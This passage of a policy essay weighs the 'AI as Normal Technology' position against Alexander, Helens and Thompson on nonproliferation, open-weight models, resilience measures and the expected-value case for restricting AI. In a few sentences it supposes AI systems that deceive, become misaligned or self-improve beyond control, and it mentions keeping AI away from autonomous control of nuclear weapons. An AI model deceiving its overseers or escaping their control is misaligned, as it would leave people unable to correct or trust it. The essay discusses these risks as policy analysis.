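| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government | Yes |
| Prepare specific defences | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | Yes |
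| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Open model releases, competition, several regulators instead of one | No, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control |

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They would also pursue the fourth, but cautiously, and want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, which includes chip export controls, licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The paper argues that enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian, because the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling. In its view, successful enforcement would also create risks. If many products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of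 them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access that safety research requires. A society that had counted on keeping AI scarce would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a model.

### Is nuclear war any less speculative?

In the AI Futures Project essay, Alexander replies that nobody has a well-founded probability of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. The historical base rate is one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but no sensible forecaster would stick to it if they saw Vladimir Putin launch nuclear weapons on live television. Alexander adds that an unknown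 fact could be decisive for either nuclear war or AI, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, or whether future AI systems will behave like agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may be zero. Hardly anyone thinks the risk of nuclear war is zero, so the tenfold disagreement doesn't refute their definition, though it shows that estimates of that risk are unreliable. Alexander's point about decisive facts is stronger, because it shows that research could change the estimates for both risks. He concludes that they differ in degree rather than in kind.

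Helens accepts the distinction for the sake of argument but groups AI with nuclear war. One better measurement can settle an asteroid's path, but the danger from AI depends on billions of decisions about how to use it and on what adversaries do with it. She is partly right. Researchers can study whether a training method produces deceptive systems, much as astronomers can measure an orbit, but they can't measure in advance how much power companies and armies will give those systems. If research showed that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, the remaining uncertainty would be much more like the uncertainty about nuclear war.

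Alexander also applies the category to the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor consider more important if AI is normal, such as growing inequality and the erosion of social trust. Nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust, and AI might even improve it. He still finds the worry extremely plausible, and he argues that people can reasonably prepare for dangers they can't model.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that past technologies have caused similar upheavals, but their argument about freedom is a better answer. Supporting newspapers restricts nobody, so a government needs less evidence to justify it than to make developers apply for licences. This argument doesn't cover every policy they might want, however. Alexander asks whether rules against AI that entrenches discrimination would meet their own standard, since people disagree about those rules too.

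He is also unimpressed by their proposed compromise of more funding for research on the risks of normal AI. By his count, papers at major AI conferences on concerns such as bias and fairness already outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. He estimates that Microsoft alone had over 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness in 2024, while all companies together had about 125 working on alignment, although the alignment figure relies on a projection from 2022.

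### March 2020

Alexander offers COVID-19 as a historical warning. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread and expected a disaster. Because most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time, "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen respected the base-raters and noted that Tetlock's research on forecasting often supports their thinking, but he admitted he was increasingly concerned, and the growthers turned out to be right.

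Alexander thinks people who dismiss speculative risks make the same mistake of treating deep uncertainty as evidence of safety. He acknowledges that his example is an alarm that came true, and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as one that didn't. He asks only that policymakers use the best tools they have, including expert judgement and common sense.

Like the base-raters, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on historical patterns in their economic argument but not in their argument about catastrophe, so the comparison fits the economic argument better.

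COVID-19 also shows when waiting for better evidence is dangerous. If infections double every four days, a government that waits two weeks will face about eleven times as many. Astronomers could safely wait because YR4's possible impact was seven years away and they needed only a few months to measure its orbit. With AI, the two sides disagree about whether the evidence will come before the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small, survivable failures to give enough warning, while Alexander expects self-improvement to leave little time to react.

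Alexander argues that preparation would be worthwhile even if the crisis were decades away. People now wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less and prescribed fewer antibiotics. He accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and that preparing for them early is less likely to help, but he doesn't think this makes early efforts worthless. For instance, if the chance that today's preparations will still be useful falls by 2% a year, it will be 36% after fifty years.

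His examples are all problems that people can now see clearly, but nobody can list what people in 2075 will regret. General preparations, such as building technical expertise in government, avoid much of this difficulty. Alexander supports many of them too, and he admits that the two sides nearly agree here.

### One model or many

The two sides disagree much more about whether spreading AI widely makes a society more resilient. Alexander finds it surprising to claim that governments would respond better to emergencies if more AI were beyond their control. He asks whether a government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies.

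Both sides can be right about different dangers. Suppose each AI model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If every product uses the same model, there is a 5% chance that they all fail together. With ten independent models, the chance that they all fail is close to zero, but the chance that at least one has the flaw rises to about 40%. Having more models is therefore safer if the danger is that everything breaks at once, as with the Windows worms, but more dangerous if one bad model is enough to cause harm, as it might be for a terrorist who wants help making a pathogen.

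Helens considers engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk, and this risk doesn't require AI to have aims of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about biological weapons is already available online, and that controls on materials and equipment work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Their argument is a good reason to strengthen those controls, but it doesn't show that the controls would be enough if AI gave many more people the necessary skill.

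Alexander also says Narayanan and Kapoor attack a position hardly anyone holds, banning open-source AI while leaving large companies alone. He doesn't want this, because he expects the large companies to build dangerous systems first. He would rather have rules for the companies, or a treaty in which the United States and China both slow down, and he thinks either would reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss licences and export controls, so they aren't attacking only bans on open models. But their argument about market concentration is much weaker against a treaty that slows all the leading companies equally.

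### Unequal costs of error

Helens argues that the size of a possible catastrophe might justify acting even if nobody can say how likely it is. She writes that the value of addressing a risk depends on its probability multiplied by its impact, and that the possible impact of AI is so large that it "dwarfs the probability". Alexander comes close to the same argument when he says policymakers should weigh trade-offs knowing that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced. But his argument doesn't depend on giving weight to a tiny probability, because he expects self-improving AI within ten years.

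Neither of them works out the sum, so the numbers here are invented to show how it goes. Suppose strict limits on AI cost society *C* if AI turns out to be normal, mostly in lost benefits, and prevent a loss of *L* if it doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that it doesn't. The limits are worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 100 times *C*, the limits are worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 1%.

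Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probabilities matter a great deal near that threshold. If the extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament stand in for *p*, the limits are justified at the median AI expert's 3% but not at the median superforecaster's 0.38%. If *L* were 1,000 times *C*, the threshold would fall to 0.1% and both forecasts would justify the limits. But *L* is also a guess. Counting everyone who might ever live can make it almost arbitrarily large, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that infinite losses lead to absurd conclusions. The same reasoning could oblige governments to prepare for an alien invasion, their example of a danger governments don't worry much about.

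The calculation also assumes that the limits work. If they prevented only a tenth of the loss, *p* would have to exceed about 9%. If they made a catastrophe more likely or more severe, no value of *p* could justify them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this could well happen, because restrictions can leave defenders without good tools, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

A reader, Aryeh Englander, responded to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on probabilities on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He pointed out that if nobody can predict the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't confidently say that restrictions would increase it. He concluded only that not knowing the risk is no reason to leave AI unrestricted, not that governments should restrict it. This is a strong objection to their claim that nonproliferation makes catastrophe more likely, though not to their argument about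 freedom.

In principle, someone could add the lost freedom to *C*, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how to quantify it. They treat it more like a condition that a policy must meet before anyone weighs its harms and benefits. Few people would apply such a condition without exceptions. Many accept quarantines during an epidemic, for example, but they do so because they can see the danger. People who see no comparable danger from AI can reasonably ask for better evidence.

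The first three groups of resilience measures don't depend on this calculation. If a measure is worth taking whether or not AI is normal, policymakers can justify it without knowing *p*. In their joint statement in Asterisk, members of both camps support independent audits during training as well as at the end, and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They also agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

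The fourth group is harder, partly because some decisions are irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. They fear that their opponents' policies would also be hard to reverse, because governments would never give up the new powers.

*Radical Optionality*, a report by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), recommends a middle course in which governments build their capacity to act and keep their options open. It assumes that AI could cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody yet knows how best to manage the risks. LawAI warns that putting off decisions because of uncertainty "carries its own risks". Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such rapid change, but they could support much of this preparation in case they are wrong.

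### Extraordinary intervention

In May 2026, Thompson wrote that the most urgent debates about AI policy depend on whether people think AI is normal. If it is, he could understand letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. If it isn't, he could understand "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products judged too dangerous. He concluded that AI's risks are abnormal, but he didn't say exactly which products governments should keep off the market.

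Kapoor and Narayanan replied on 21 May. In the Knight Institute version of their reply, they suggest three signs of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, places the burden on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these signs a policy shows, the stronger its justification has to be. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention and export controls on chips as a modest one. Requiring government approval for every new model would go much further.

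Kapoor and Narayanan expect mild restrictions to lead to severe ones. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military force, though it could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They say adversaries can match the best models within months, so a government serious about keeping dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps published research. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where those measures would stop.

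They cite the history of the internet as a warning that legislators can overreach when a technology is new. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. These cases also show that courts and legislators can correct such mistakes, which makes a slide towards ever stricter control look less inevitable.

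Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest practical argument is that restrictions can give defenders only a few months before similar abilities become widely available. How useful those months are depends on what defenders can do with them. A software company might repair a dangerous flaw in that time, but a small hospital might not have anyone to install the repair. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say testing before release could give defenders useful time, and they want governments to spend more on AI-assisted security checks for schools, hospitals and power grids.

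Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators, agencies and thousands of organisations to cooperate, and decades of accumulated procedures have made the American government bad at that. A president can restrict AI companies without that cooperation, and it is satisfying to make the companies that create a risk pay for it. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may have to adopt harsher and less effective measures later. Some of that may already be happening, since the American government began reviewing proposed model releases in June.

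Their explanation also weakens their proposal. They compare the likely drawbacks of nonproliferation with the benefits resilience would bring if governments carried it out well, but by their account the United States rarely does. In May they could not name any concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.
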